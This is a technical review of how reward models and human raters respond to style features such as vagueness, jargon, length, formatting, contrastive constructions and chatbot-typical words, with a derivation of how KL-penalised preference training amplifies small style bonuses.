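| Feature | Change in how often the exaggerated version wins | Change in disagreement with people |
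|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The reward models clearly moved closer to people's preferences only for vagueness and jargon. They had already preferred lists at the same rate as people, so reducing that preference could hardly help. Their RewardBench scores barely changed.

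GPT-4o had rewritten only the rejected answer in each new training pair, so a reward model could have learned to penalize GPT-4o's wording instead of the feature. But GPT-4o had rewritten both versions of each test answer, so penalizing its wording would not have helped much on the test. The reward models therefore probably did learn something about the features themselves.

The retraining reduced reward models' preference for vague answers, which are probably more likely under a base model, and their tolerance for jargon, which is probably less likely. Reducing α alone would have made them more tolerant of jargon. However, each feature had its own retraining run, so a lower α could still partly explain the weaker preference for vague answers. A run that combined vagueness, jargon and length is stronger evidence that α alone doesn't explain the changes. With 500 pairs for each feature, it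 lowered the win rate for vague answers from about 61 to 38.5 percent and for jargon from 47.5 to just over 23 percent. If the assumptions about base-model likelihood are right, no single change in α would lower both.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues instead removed format preferences during the original training. They trained the reward model to produce two scores whose sum predicted the raters' choices. A penalty discouraged one score from correlating with the number of bold words or list items, so that only the other score would reflect format. This change lowered the win rate of bold versions from 89 to 50.5 percent and that of lists from 92.5 to 53 percent, while accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same or improved. Deleting every pair that contained bold type or lists removed 57 percent of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

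The penalty removes any reward that rises with the number of list items, including any reward for the change in likelihood that a list brings. Its success therefore doesn't show whether the reward model was rewarding the lists themselves or the change in likelihood. It does show that a developer can remove a format preference without knowing which of these caused it.

### Style in competition with correctness

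A preference for style matters most when the better-styled answer is wrong. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-BENCH*, built a test of this from 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a correct or appropriate answer and a faulty one, and each of these comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. A reward model scores all six, which gives nine comparisons between a good answer and a faulty one:

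- easy: the good answer has the more elaborate style
- normal: both have the same style
- hard: the faulty answer has the more elaborate style

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average of the nearly 40 reward models, was right in 89.0 percent of easy comparisons, 74.7 percent of normal ones and 46.6 percent of hard ones. The same answers appear in the easy and hard comparisons, so a reward model that ignored style would score about equally in both, and the 42-point gap measures how much style interferes. These results for 2024 reward models are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful.

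In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted chance that raters choose this longer, wrong sentence over the correct one is 54 or 55 percent.

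That closing clause is a conventional ending that would probably raise the average log-likelihood, so this example is compatible with a preference for typical text. The same is probably true of moving from concise to detailed answers in general. The effect of Markdown is unclear. Liu and colleagues did not measure base-model perplexity, so typicality may account for some of the 42-point gap.

It also includes a large effect of length, and probably of content. In the chat section, correct answers average 40 tokens in the concise style, 351 in detailed plain text and 423 with Markdown. The two detailed styles also differ in more than formatting. In the safety section, the version with Markdown has 385 tokens and the plain one only 172. Removing headings and asterisks could not shorten an answer that much, so GPT-4o must also have dropped some of the text, despite instructions not to change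 the content.

SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, by contrast, leaned towards the less elaborate answers, as it was right in 57.5 percent of easy comparisons and 69.4 percent of hard ones. Its difference from the Skywork model is weaker evidence than the differences among the three reward models built on Llama 3 8B, because SOLAR and Skywork have different base models. But a detailed answer is unlikely to be more predictable under one modern base model and less predictable under another, so the opposite preferences again suggest that more than typicality is involved.

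One part of the study did use likelihoods. A chatbot trained directly on preference pairs can serve as a reward model if its developers compare it with the reference model from which its training started:

reward = log-likelihood under the trained chatbot − log-likelihood under the reference model

Liu and colleagues tested four such chatbots with and without the second term. Including it raised average accuracy from 44.6–54.4 percent to 57.5–62.1 percent. Length is a simpler explanation for this gain than the correction for typicality. The formula uses total log-likelihoods, so without the second term the score would nearly always favour the concise answer. That answer is wrong in easy comparisons and right in hard ones, so average accuracy would be near 50 percent. The reference model was also instruction-tuned, so its likelihoods already reflected some chatbot style.

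### Preferences among competent pieces of creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models recognise good style. It used WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts written by language models, including poems, stories, speeches and product reviews. An automatic filter removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators rated the rest from 0 to 3, and a pair entered the set only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text.

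Four reward models that output a single score agreed with the annotators 52.7 percent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50. But RM-Mistral-7B reached 62.6 percent in English, far too high for chance with 1,200 pairs. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B and the mathematics reward model AceMath-7B both scored 46.8 percent in English. Their results are identical in seven of the eight genres, which suggests that someone copied one row of the table by mistake. Leaving out one of the two rows raises the average only to about 53.5 percent.

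The pairs are less closely matched in length than the paper's description implies. Preferred English texts average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. A reward model that favoured longer texts would gain some accuracy from this difference, so a preference for length does not explain the low scores.

On Ying and colleagues' rating scale, a competent but predictable text got 2 points and an original one got 3. In English, the median rating was 3 for preferred texts and 2 for rejected ones, so in a typical pair the preferred text is original and the rejected one is predictable. They did not measure perplexity, but the preferred text is probably the less likely one under a base model. A reward model that scored texts only by typicality would then choose the rejected text most of the time.

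Some results look like a general preference for predictable text. AceMath matched the annotators' choices on only 33.9 percent of the English fiction pairs and 21.7 percent of the script pairs. But RM-Mistral matched them on 62.9 and 78.3 percent of the same pairs, so not all reward models have this preference. The script figures also deserve little weight, since they are consistent with a sample of only 23 pairs. The paper's widest swing, from 18.2 to 81.8 percent on Chinese poetry, would be the difference between 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11.

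A reward model could give much higher scores to texts with neat headings and balanced sentences and still agree with the annotators only half the time, if those features were equally common in good and mediocre texts. An accuracy near 50 percent therefore does not rule out a strong effect of style on the scores. The study shows that a high reward for style is a poor predictor of whether trained readers admire that style.

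### Preferences that survive a paraphrase

Reward also depends on content. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 2,830 pairs of answers to questions from individual users. In each pair, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet criteria known to matter to that user and the other to avoid meeting them. To check whether reward models were just recognising a difference in style, the researchers had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct change the vocabulary and sentence structure of both answers while keeping their meaning.

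Six reward models chose the intended answer between 59.5 and 68.0 percent of the time before the answers were paraphrased. Paraphrasing changed their accuracy by between −2.1 and +0.8 percentage points, which suggests that the models scored answers largely on content.

Two details make the result less certain. For four of the six reward models, the accuracy reported for the original answers differs by about 3 to 7 points from the accuracy given elsewhere in the paper, which is more than any change after paraphrasing. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to pick the intended answer from style alone, using either the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" or measures such as length and punctuation. These were right 61 to 65 percent of the time. Ma and colleagues consider this too low for style to be a reliable cue, but the reward models were about as accurate. The classifiers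 had the advantage of training on similar pairs, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward models used style. Running the classifiers again on the paraphrased answers would show whether paraphrasing had removed the stylistic difference.

Even if done flawlessly, this test would provide little evidence of how much reward models value style, because the same model paraphrased both answers. A style that raised both scores by 0.5 would leave the choice between them unchanged. The study also did not measure perplexity. An instruction-tuned model's paraphrases are probably more predictable than the originals, but if the gain is similar for both answers, it also cancels out. The same material could be used to test style by paraphrasing only one answer in each pair and measuring its likelihood before and after.

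## Experiments that change single words and constructions

Changing one clause or word leaves more of an answer intact than rewriting it for length or jargon, and makes any change in likelihood easier to trace. Two studies of reward models have tested edits of this size on constructions that reject one idea in favour of another, and one study of human raters has tested them on single words. None of the three measured how probable the edited texts were under a base model.

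### Three versions of a "rather than" sentence

For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, researchers took 424 sentences containing "rather than" from papers on language processing, 90 of them from 2019 and the rest from 2026. They compared three versions of each sentence. In an invented example, these would be:

- as written: "We report the median rather than the mean."
- control: "We report the median in all five languages."
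- deleted: "We report the median."

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the control clauses, which had to be within one word of the original's length and contain no marker of contrast. Each prompt contained the preceding sentence of the paper and a request for the next one. The four reward models, all from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, scored each version as the reply. The table gives the average difference in reward and, in brackets, the share of sentences in which the difference was positive.

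| Starting model | As written minus deleted | Control minus deleted | As written minus control | As written minus control, 2019 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 (89%) | 0.62 (76%) | 0.26 (71%) | 0.15 (62%) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 (84%) | 0.54 (73%) | 0.29 (67%) | 0.07 (51%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 (89%) | 0.91 (75%) | 0.63 (71%) | 0.26 (58%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 (76%) | 1.33 (64%) | 1.13 (70%) | 0.96 (67%) |

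All four reward models scored the sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than without it. The control clause produced 54 to 70 percent of this gain, so much of the gain came from having any clause at all. Each model still scored the original higher than the control, by 0.26 to 1.13. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these gaps correspond to a predicted preference for the original of 56 to 76 percent.

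The researchers also checked whether sentiment explained the result. GPT-6-sol rated the sentiment of each version from −2 to +2, and the averages were close, at 0.02 for the original, 0.13 for the control and 0.07 for the deleted version. In a regression of the reward difference on the sentiment difference, all four reward models still significantly preferred the original to the control.

The researchers state two main limits. All four reward models come from one series, so other developers' models may behave differently. The experiment also uses only one control clause per sentence, so it can't separate the effect of the contrastive form from the effect of the information about the rejected alternative. In the invented example, a reward model might score the sentence higher because of the phrase "rather than" or because of the information that the mean was not used.

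The extra reward does not seem to go mainly to the most useful clauses. Two of the researchers had labelled the sentences as annoying or legitimate without knowing which year they came from. With clause length held fixed, keeping the clause raised the reward by 0.26 to 1.69 more in sentences the first annotator had labelled annoying than in those labelled legitimate. The difference was significant for three of the four reward models. The second annotator's labels gave no significant difference, and the two annotators had labelled only 40 and 26 of these sentences as annoying, so this is weak evidence against the quality explanation.

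### Whether likelihood could explain the result

Likelihood could favour either the original or the control. After "the median rather", the word "than" is almost certain and "the mean" is an easy guess, whereas the control clause introduces a new fact. If most sentences are like this, the original is more predictable, and a preference for typical text could account for some or all of the gap. However, Claude wrote the control clauses, and in *Voice Under Revision*, AI rewrites were more predictable than the human originals. If that also holds for short clauses, the control may be more predictable, and the gap would understate the preference for the original wording.

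The weaker result for 2019 sentences is consistent with likelihood affecting the scores. Only two of the four reward models clearly preferred the original to the control in these sentences. Excluding the 2019 sentences from the averages leaves gaps of about 0.29, 0.35, 0.73 and 1.18 for the 2026 sentences, all larger than the corresponding gaps for 2019. A person wrote the original clause in the 2019 sentences and a chatbot wrote the control, whereas a chatbot may have written both in the 2026 sentences. If reward models favour predictable chatbot prose, the control would have an advantage in the 2019 sentences that it often lacks in the newer ones.

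The difference could have other causes. The rejected alternatives in 2019 papers may contain different information. The researchers also extracted the 2019 text from PDF files, and any extraction errors in the original clause would lower its score but not the control's. The estimates for 2019 are less precise because they come from only 90 sentences. Base-model likelihoods for the existing versions would help to decide between these explanations.

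### "Rather than" in preference data

To find out whether raters reward the phrase, the researchers used logistic regression on four preference datasets to predict the chosen answer from whether each answer contains the phrase, controlling for length. An odds ratio above 1 means that an answer containing the phrase is more likely to be chosen.

| Construction | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) |
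|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| instead of | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.31 |
| not X but Y | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| X, not Y | 1.24 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| not only X but Y | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.41 | 1.13 |

People favoured "rather than" more than the AI raters did. When people chose between two otherwise similar answers of the same length, the one with the phrase had a 58 percent chance of winning (odds ratio 1.37). The chance was 52 percent in the Tülu 3 data, and GPT-4's choices in UltraFeedback showed no preference.

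The predictability of "rather than" is too small a factor to explain why people prefer answers that contain it. With the α values that Zhang and colleagues estimated from human ratings, 0.57 to 0.65, an odds ratio of 1.37 would require a likelihood advantage of about 0.5 nats per token. That is about 100 nats in a 200-token answer, far more than one short phrase can plausibly add. But answers that contain the phrase may differ in many other ways. For example, better chatbots may use it more often, and their answers may be both more useful and more predictable throughout.

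A preference for common wording also does not explain the results for "instead of" well. The phrase was slightly more common than "rather than" in the 2019 papers (0.165 uses per 1,000 words against 0.134), but both AI raters favoured it less. However, research papers are only a rough guide to how common a phrase is in general text, and "instead of" may be typical of more casual answers that the raters disliked for other reasons.

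A demand for honesty may contribute to the preference. The developers of UltraFeedback had given chatbots randomly chosen instructions, such as to be helpful or to be honest. The honesty instruction raised the odds of using "rather than" by 15 percent compared with the helpfulness instruction. The researchers suggest that mentioning a stronger claim and declining to make it can look like careful calibration. If raters value that appearance, the reward comes partly from the construction's meaning, and controlling for perplexity would not remove that part.

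### "Rather than" across the stages of Tülu 3

To test whether preference training on such data makes a chatbot use "rather than" more often, the researchers compared three versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open chatbot whose developers released a version after each training stage. The first version had learned from example answers, the second had also trained directly on preference pairs, and the third had then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each version wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of real papers.

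The final model used the phrase no more often than the first version did. For the 2019 abstracts, the rate was 0.04 uses per 1,000 words in the first version, 0.09 after training on preference pairs and 0.04 in the final model. For the 2026 abstracts, the rate fell from 0.44 to 0.22 and then to 0.21. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same abstracts, used the phrase 0.75 times per 1,000 words for the 2019 set and 1.03 times for the 2026 set.

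These rates are imprecise because the Tülu papers were short and seldom contained the phrase. For the 2019 abstracts, only three to six of the 45 papers at each stage contained it. The developers also trained Tülu 3 directly on preference pairs in which "rather than" had an odds ratio of only 1.09, so a large increase would have been surprising. The result suggests that preference training doesn't always produce the habit, but it doesn't show what would happen if a chatbot were trained on scores from the Skywork reward models.

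### The Mandarin "not X, but Y"

Peng and colleagues studied a related construction in Mandarin, *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X but Y"). They also examined whether the context calls for rejecting X. For example, telling a user that the problem is not the processor but the disk makes sense if the user has just said that a faster processor did not help, but not if nobody has mentioned the processor.

The researchers collected answers from five commercial chatbots to 1,061 Chinese prompts. The chatbots used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a collection of human texts, although the people had been responding to different prompts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified 307 uses, and the researchers audited its labels. Of these uses, 46 percent were necessary, 53 percent were correct but optional, and about 1 percent were defective. The optional uses were mostly unnecessary because nothing in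 the context had raised X or because the answer had already dealt with it. Two people trained in linguistics agreed on the main category for 77 of 100 sampled uses.

The study defines four variants of each answer:

- the original, "not X, but Y"
- a reordered version, "Y, not X"
- a version that puts Y and the rejection of X in separate sentences
- an affirmative version that keeps only Y

The published comparisons use all but the third. Because reward models score on different scales, the researchers also standardised the differences:

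standardised contrast = (reward of original − reward of variant) / standard deviation of the rewards of the originals

In optional uses, three of the five reward models preferred the original to the reordered version in 68 to 77 percent of untied pairs. These were FsfairX, OffsetBias and Skywork's 8B Qwen3 model, which was also used in the "rather than" test. ArmoRM preferred the original less strongly, and InternLM2 preferred the reordered version.

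For the pairs that the researchers matched on quality, the table gives the original's wins, losses and ties, followed by its win rate excluding ties.

| Reward model | Original against "Y, not X" | Original against Y alone |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 36–10–11 (78%) | 39–18–2 (68%) |
| Skywork | 30–11–26 (73%) | 36–16–19 (69%) |
| OffsetBias | 38–14–5 (73%) | 29–26–4 (53%) |
| ArmoRM | 24–20–13 (55%) | 38–17–4 (69%) |
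| InternLM2 | 16–28–23 (36%) | 28–24–19 (54%) |

The percentages overstate some preferences. Skywork gave both versions the same score in 26 of 67 word-order comparisons, possibly because the edit changed only one sentence of a complete answer. In the "rather than" test, where it scored a single sentence, Skywork preferred the longer version 89 percent of the time.

The original order may well be more predictable, because "but" is very likely to follow "not X," while "not X" is hard to predict from "Y" alone. But typicality alone can't explain all the results, because reward models with the same base model again disagree. FsfairX, OffsetBias and ArmoRM all start from Llama 3 8B, yet FsfairX preferred the original order in 78 percent of untied pairs and ArmoRM in 55 percent. That 23-point gap is only slightly larger than its margin of error, about 19 points, but the three models also differ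 on the affirmative version, where OffsetBias, rather than ArmoRM, has almost no preference.

### Whether evaluators favour the form where it is needed

An evaluator that rewards the construction for being useful should favour it more when the context requires a correction. To test this, the researchers subtracted the average standardised contrast for optional uses from the average for necessary ones.

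For word order, the difference across the reward models was 0.002 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.009 to 0.013. For keeping the rejected X at all, the difference was 0.015, with an interval from just above zero to 0.030. The reward models may be slightly sensitive to whether a correction is needed when an edit removes it. Both figures look small partly because the standard deviation covers answers to very different prompts, whose scores can differ for reasons unrelated to quality. The researchers do not claim that reward models treat necessary and optional uses identically.

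Two LLM judges gave similar results. Their preferences were scored from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and averaged over both orders of presentation. When nothing in the context raised X, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the original 0.630 against the affirmative version and 0.563 against the reordered one. GPT-6.1-sol was closer to a tie, at 0.519 and 0.517. Neither judge favoured the construction measurably more where the answer needed it.

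One answer about Lionel Messi's World Cup title uses the construction to reject the idea that the title matters because he finally won, although nobody had suggested this. Claude called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately". FsfairX and Skywork also scored it above the reordered version. An LLM judge's explanation may not describe what caused its choice. But smoothness is close to fluency, so the preference may be for fluency rather than for the construction itself, which a likelihood measurement could help to test.

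### Training checkpoints for the Mandarin construction

Peng and colleagues also tested 12 versions of five open model families at different stages of training. All five families used the construction more after training on example answers than as base models. In the two families with a version trained on preference pairs, use rose further, by 0.15 occurrences per 10,000 characters in Tülu 3 and 0.12 in OLMo 2.

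The increases are small, and some depend on how the researchers treated unusual answers. Excluding answers that hit the length limit reverses OLMo 2's first increase, and much of the density in another model family, MiMo, comes from concentrated repetition. Ten of the 12 versions used the construction fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 in the human texts and at least 2.38 for the commercial chatbots.

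The preference data offer little support for an explanation based on raters' choices. The construction appeared in 86 chosen and 75 rejected answers in the Tülu 3 data, and in 253 chosen and 200 rejected answers in the OLMo 2 data. With controls for length and the share of Chinese text, the odds ratios were 0.95 and 1.04, and 1 was well within both confidence intervals. However, fewer than one in a thousand answers contained the construction, so these datasets would probably not reveal a modest preference.

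### Words that became more common after training

Research on single words began with vocabulary that seemed typical of chatbots. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that had become much more common in scientific abstracts and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused. They also measured per-word entropy, which is related to perplexity, in abstracts by people and by ChatGPT. Under the base version of Llama 2, the two were almost equal, at 1.616 for people and 1.633 for ChatGPT. Under the chat version, ChatGPT's abstracts were clearly easier to predict, at 0.886 compared with 1.051 for people.

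The comparison covers whole abstracts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the 21 words. Llama 2's pretraining data may also have included some of the human abstracts, which would make them look more predictable. An accompanying experiment with human raters was inconclusive.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, searched for words that human feedback might have promoted. They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, then compared how often each word appeared. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the tuned model's, and the verb "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The method can't isolate the effect of human feedback, because the instruction-tuned model had also gone through other kinds of training. It also picks up some words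 by accident, such as "radar", which the tuned model repeated from a few abstracts on that subject.

A base model usually assigns a low probability to words it seldom writes. If raters or reward models prefer text with many such words, typicality under that base model probably doesn't explain the preference, though the rest of the text could still be more predictable.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer these words. They scored each word by dividing its percentage increase by 1,000, and each text by adding up its words' scores. Llama Instruct wrote hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts from keywords, and the researchers discarded versions with well-known chatbot words such as "realm". From the rest they selected 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of nearly equal length. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7. One use of "nuanced"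 adds 8.3, more than the average high-scoring version's total, but this score is based on only one or two uses in the base model's 2.3 million words.

The researchers recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries where English is widely used, because companies often hire raters in such places. After removing careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings. People chose the high-scoring version over the low-scoring one 52.4 percent of the time.

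A chi-square test gave p < 0.01, but it treats the ratings as independent, although they come from only 30 pairs and each participant rated up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and pairs. It gives the same 52.4 percent, with a standard error of about 1.6 points (the estimate divided by its reported z-value). This figure should be compared with 50 percent, but the researchers tested whether it differs from zero. The 2.4-point difference from 50 percent is only about 1.5 standard errors (p ≈ 0.13), so it could be due to chance.

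People chose the high-scoring version only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 percent in the other pairs. Judging from the overall average, about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that readers may have noticed "nuanced" and reacted against it. If so, a word's effect can reverse once people associate it with chatbots.

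Neither version's perplexity is known. With the estimates of α from HelpSteer, an average advantage of only 0.15 to 0.17 nats per token would produce a 52.4 percent preference. The selected words probably make the high-scoring version less predictable, but a handful of words has little effect on an average over 105 words, and the rest of the text also differed. The experiment also did not use a reward model.

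### A perplexity-controlled version of the "rather than" test

The sentiment check in the "rather than" study could easily become a perplexity control. The researchers have published their code and data, so the first step would be to score the existing sentences with a base model. The regression would then use the difference in log-likelihood instead of the difference in sentiment:

reward of original − reward of control = γ + α × (log-likelihood of original − log-likelihood of control) + error

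The constant γ is the average preference for the original when both versions are equally likely. The log-likelihoods should be summed from the point where the two versions diverge to the end of the sentence. The base model should score each version directly after the preceding sentence of the paper.

If each sentence had ten controls instead of one, comparing the controls' rewards and likelihoods would show how much a more predictable clause raises the reward when no version contains a contrast.

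The reward model built on Qwen3 8B scored the original 0.63 higher than the control on average. To use invented figures, if the original clause were 4 nats more likely in total than the control, and each extra nat among the controls raised the reward by 0.05, likelihood would account for 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 of the gap. That would leave 0.43, or 68 percent. Each nat would have to add about 0.16 to explain the whole gap.

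A researcher could also compare the original with whichever of the ten controls is closest in likelihood. The reported results allow a rough estimate of how many sentences this would take. For the same reward model, the original scored higher in 71 percent of sentences, and the average gap was 0.63. If the gaps follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.1. With 100 closely matched sentences, the margin of error would be about 0.22, which is small enough to detect a remaining preference of 0.43 but not one of 0.10.

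To separate the phrase from the information it introduces, the test also needs versions that keep the rejected alternative:

- "We report the median rather than the mean."
- "We report the median instead of the mean."
- "We report the median and not the mean."

If reward models favor "rather than" itself, the first version should score highest at equal likelihood. If they favor any statement of what the researchers rejected, all three should score about the same and higher than the control. If they favor only typical text, no version should score systematically higher than another once their likelihoods are equal. Human readers would still have to compare the original with the matched controls, since an equally probable clause can be less informative.

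The likelihoods should come from both the pretrained models behind the reward models and an older pretrained model, because "rather than" has become much more common in recent papers. Reporting results separately for sentences from 2019 and 2026 would show whether the weaker preference in the older sentences disappears at equal likelihood. Testing reward models from other developers would address a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

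The Mandarin pairs already cover five reward models, and one set of likelihoods from Llama 3 8B could be used for three of them. Only 57 to 71 pairs remain in each comparison after quality matching, so discarding those with unequal likelihood would leave too few. Adding the likelihood difference to a regression would keep all of them, but with so few pairs it could detect only a fairly strong preference.

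## How preference training acts on a leftover style preference

A style preference too weak for most experiments to detect can still change a chatbot's writing a great deal. The size of the change depends on how often the chatbot used the style before preference training and on the strength of the KL penalty, which discourages the chatbot from moving away from its starting point.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

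A chatbot's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers to a prompt. Let π(y) be the probability of answer y in the chatbot during training, and π_ref(y) its probability in the reference model. The reference model is usually the same chatbot after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, but before preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard goal as:

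maximise: average reward − β × average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Both averages are over the chatbot's answers. The second is the KL divergence, and β sets how strongly training penalizes it. An answer ten times as probable as in the reference model gets a penalty of about 2.3 × β, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3.

At the best policy, the reward minus this cost is the same for every answer. If it were higher for answer A than for answer B, moving a little probability from B to A would improve the total. Setting r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives:

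best π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that the reward consists of usefulness u(y), the typicality term α × log π_ref(y), and a bonus d for answers with a certain style feature. (The bonus d is the style weight that earlier equations called γ.) Since exp(α × log π_ref(y) / β) is the same as π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, the best policy is proportional to:

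- for a styled answer: π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp((u(y) + d) / β)
- for a plain answer: π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y) / β)

Zhang and colleagues derive the same formula without the bonus.

### Sharpening compared with a style bonus

The typicality term exaggerates existing differences in probability. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so an answer that was three times as probable as another equally useful one becomes nine times as probable. As the exponent grows, the chatbot comes closer to always giving the most probable of its equally useful answers. Zhang and colleagues describe typicality as a tie-breaker, which matters most in tasks such as joke writing, where many answers are about equally good.

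The style bonus instead multiplies the odds of a styled answer by exp(d/β), however rare the style was. Suppose α is zero, all answers are equally useful, and d is 0.1. If β is 0.05, the odds grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A feature that appeared in 5 percent of answers now appears in 28 percent, because its odds rise from 0.053 to 0.389. The table shows the result for other values of β.

| β | Factor by which the odds grow | New share of styled answers (from 5%) |
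|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 28% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 89% |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a bonus of 0.1 means raters would choose the styled answer 52.5 percent of the time. A study would need about 1,500 independent pairs to measure that with a margin of error of 2.5 points, so many experiments on style could easily have missed a preference this small.

The formula describes the best possible policy, which a real training run may never reach. One of the reward models in the "rather than" test scored the original sentence 0.63 higher than the control, and with a β of 0.05, that gap would multiply the odds of the original by about 300,000. The same β also has a different effect with each reward model, because reward models score on different scales. The table therefore shows how a small bonus can grow, but not what any particular chatbot will do.

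A bonus adds little to the frequency of a style that the reference model almost never uses. Multiplying odds of one in a million by 7.4 still leaves the style almost absent. Supervised fine-tuning therefore largely determines which styles preference training can make common.

Sharpening can also make a rare feature more common if the styled answers all use the same stock wording. Suppose one styled answer has a probability of 5 percent and 95 plain answers have 1 percent each. Squaring these probabilities gives 0.0025 for the styled answer and 95 × 0.0001 = 0.0095 for the plain ones together, so the styled share rises from 5 to 21 percent without any style bonus. A rise in a rare feature therefore doesn't prove that there is a style bonus. A researcher would also have to check whether the reference model gave individual styled answers unusually high probabilities.

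When a style makes answers less probable, the style bonus and the typicality term work against each other. Suppose a flourish lowers an answer's total log-likelihood by 4 nats, and α is 0.02 per nat. The typicality term then cancels 0.08 of the flourish's 0.10 bonus. With a β of 0.05, the share of answers containing the flourish rises only from 5 to about 7 percent. If a developer removed the typicality term from the reward, the share would rise to 28 percent. Correcting for likelihood can therefore make an unwanted style more common.

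### Habits that come from the reference model

If raters are indifferent to a style, d is zero and the model keeps using the style as often as the reference model did. A reference model that uses headings in 80 percent of equally useful answers will still use them in 80 percent after ideal preference training with α at zero. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty passes on the reference model's biases in this way even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. A style's high frequency is therefore not evidence that the reward model favours it.

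Xiao and colleagues also show that the usual method can turn a modest majority preference into near-unanimity, which they call preference collapse. They propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards a spread of answers. Ideally, the chatbot's probabilities then match the reward model's preferences. With only two possible answers, if raters preferred the styled one 52.5 percent of the time, the chatbot would give it 52.5 percent of the time. In an experiment with Llama 2 7B, a version of this method reduced the divergence between the chatbot's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. Such a method would limit how far training amplifies a style preference but would not remove the preference from the reward model.

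### Why the measured α doesn't fit the formula directly

Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 to 0.65 from human ratings, using the average log-likelihood per token. The formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer, so it can't use their estimates unchanged.

Suppose two answers of 200 tokens differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token, or 20 nats in total. Multiplying the average by an α of 0.57 gives a reward difference of 0.057, which corresponds to a 51.4 percent preference for the more typical answer. Multiplying the total instead would give 11.4 and make the preference practically certain, which is plainly wrong.

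For answers that all have 200 tokens, the equivalent α for the total is 0.57 / 200 = 0.00285. With a β of 0.05, the exponent in the formula is then 1.06, whereas the unconverted value would give 12.4. The effect still isn't negligible, because small differences per token add up over a long answer. In this example, the odds of the more typical answer over the other grow by a factor of about 3.1.

The conversion depends on answer length, and the same calculation gives an exponent of 1.23 for 50-token answers. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a positive α favours already probable answers still holds among answers of equal length, but we can't tell from their figures how strongly an actual training run sharpens a chatbot's answers.

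The formula also assumes that one model supplies both the typicality term and the KL penalty. If raters like text that is typical of the base model, but the reference is a supervised chatbot, the best policy is instead proportional to:

π_ref(y) × π_base(y)^(α/β) × exp((u(y) + d × s(y)) / β)

Here s(y) is 1 for styled answers and 0 for plain ones. The typicality term now pulls the chatbot towards wording to which the base model assigns high probability. If supervised fine-tuning has given the chatbot a style that is rare in ordinary text, this pull would weaken that style.

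### What direct preference optimisation corrects

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its starting point is the formula for the best policy, rearranged to give the reward:

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z

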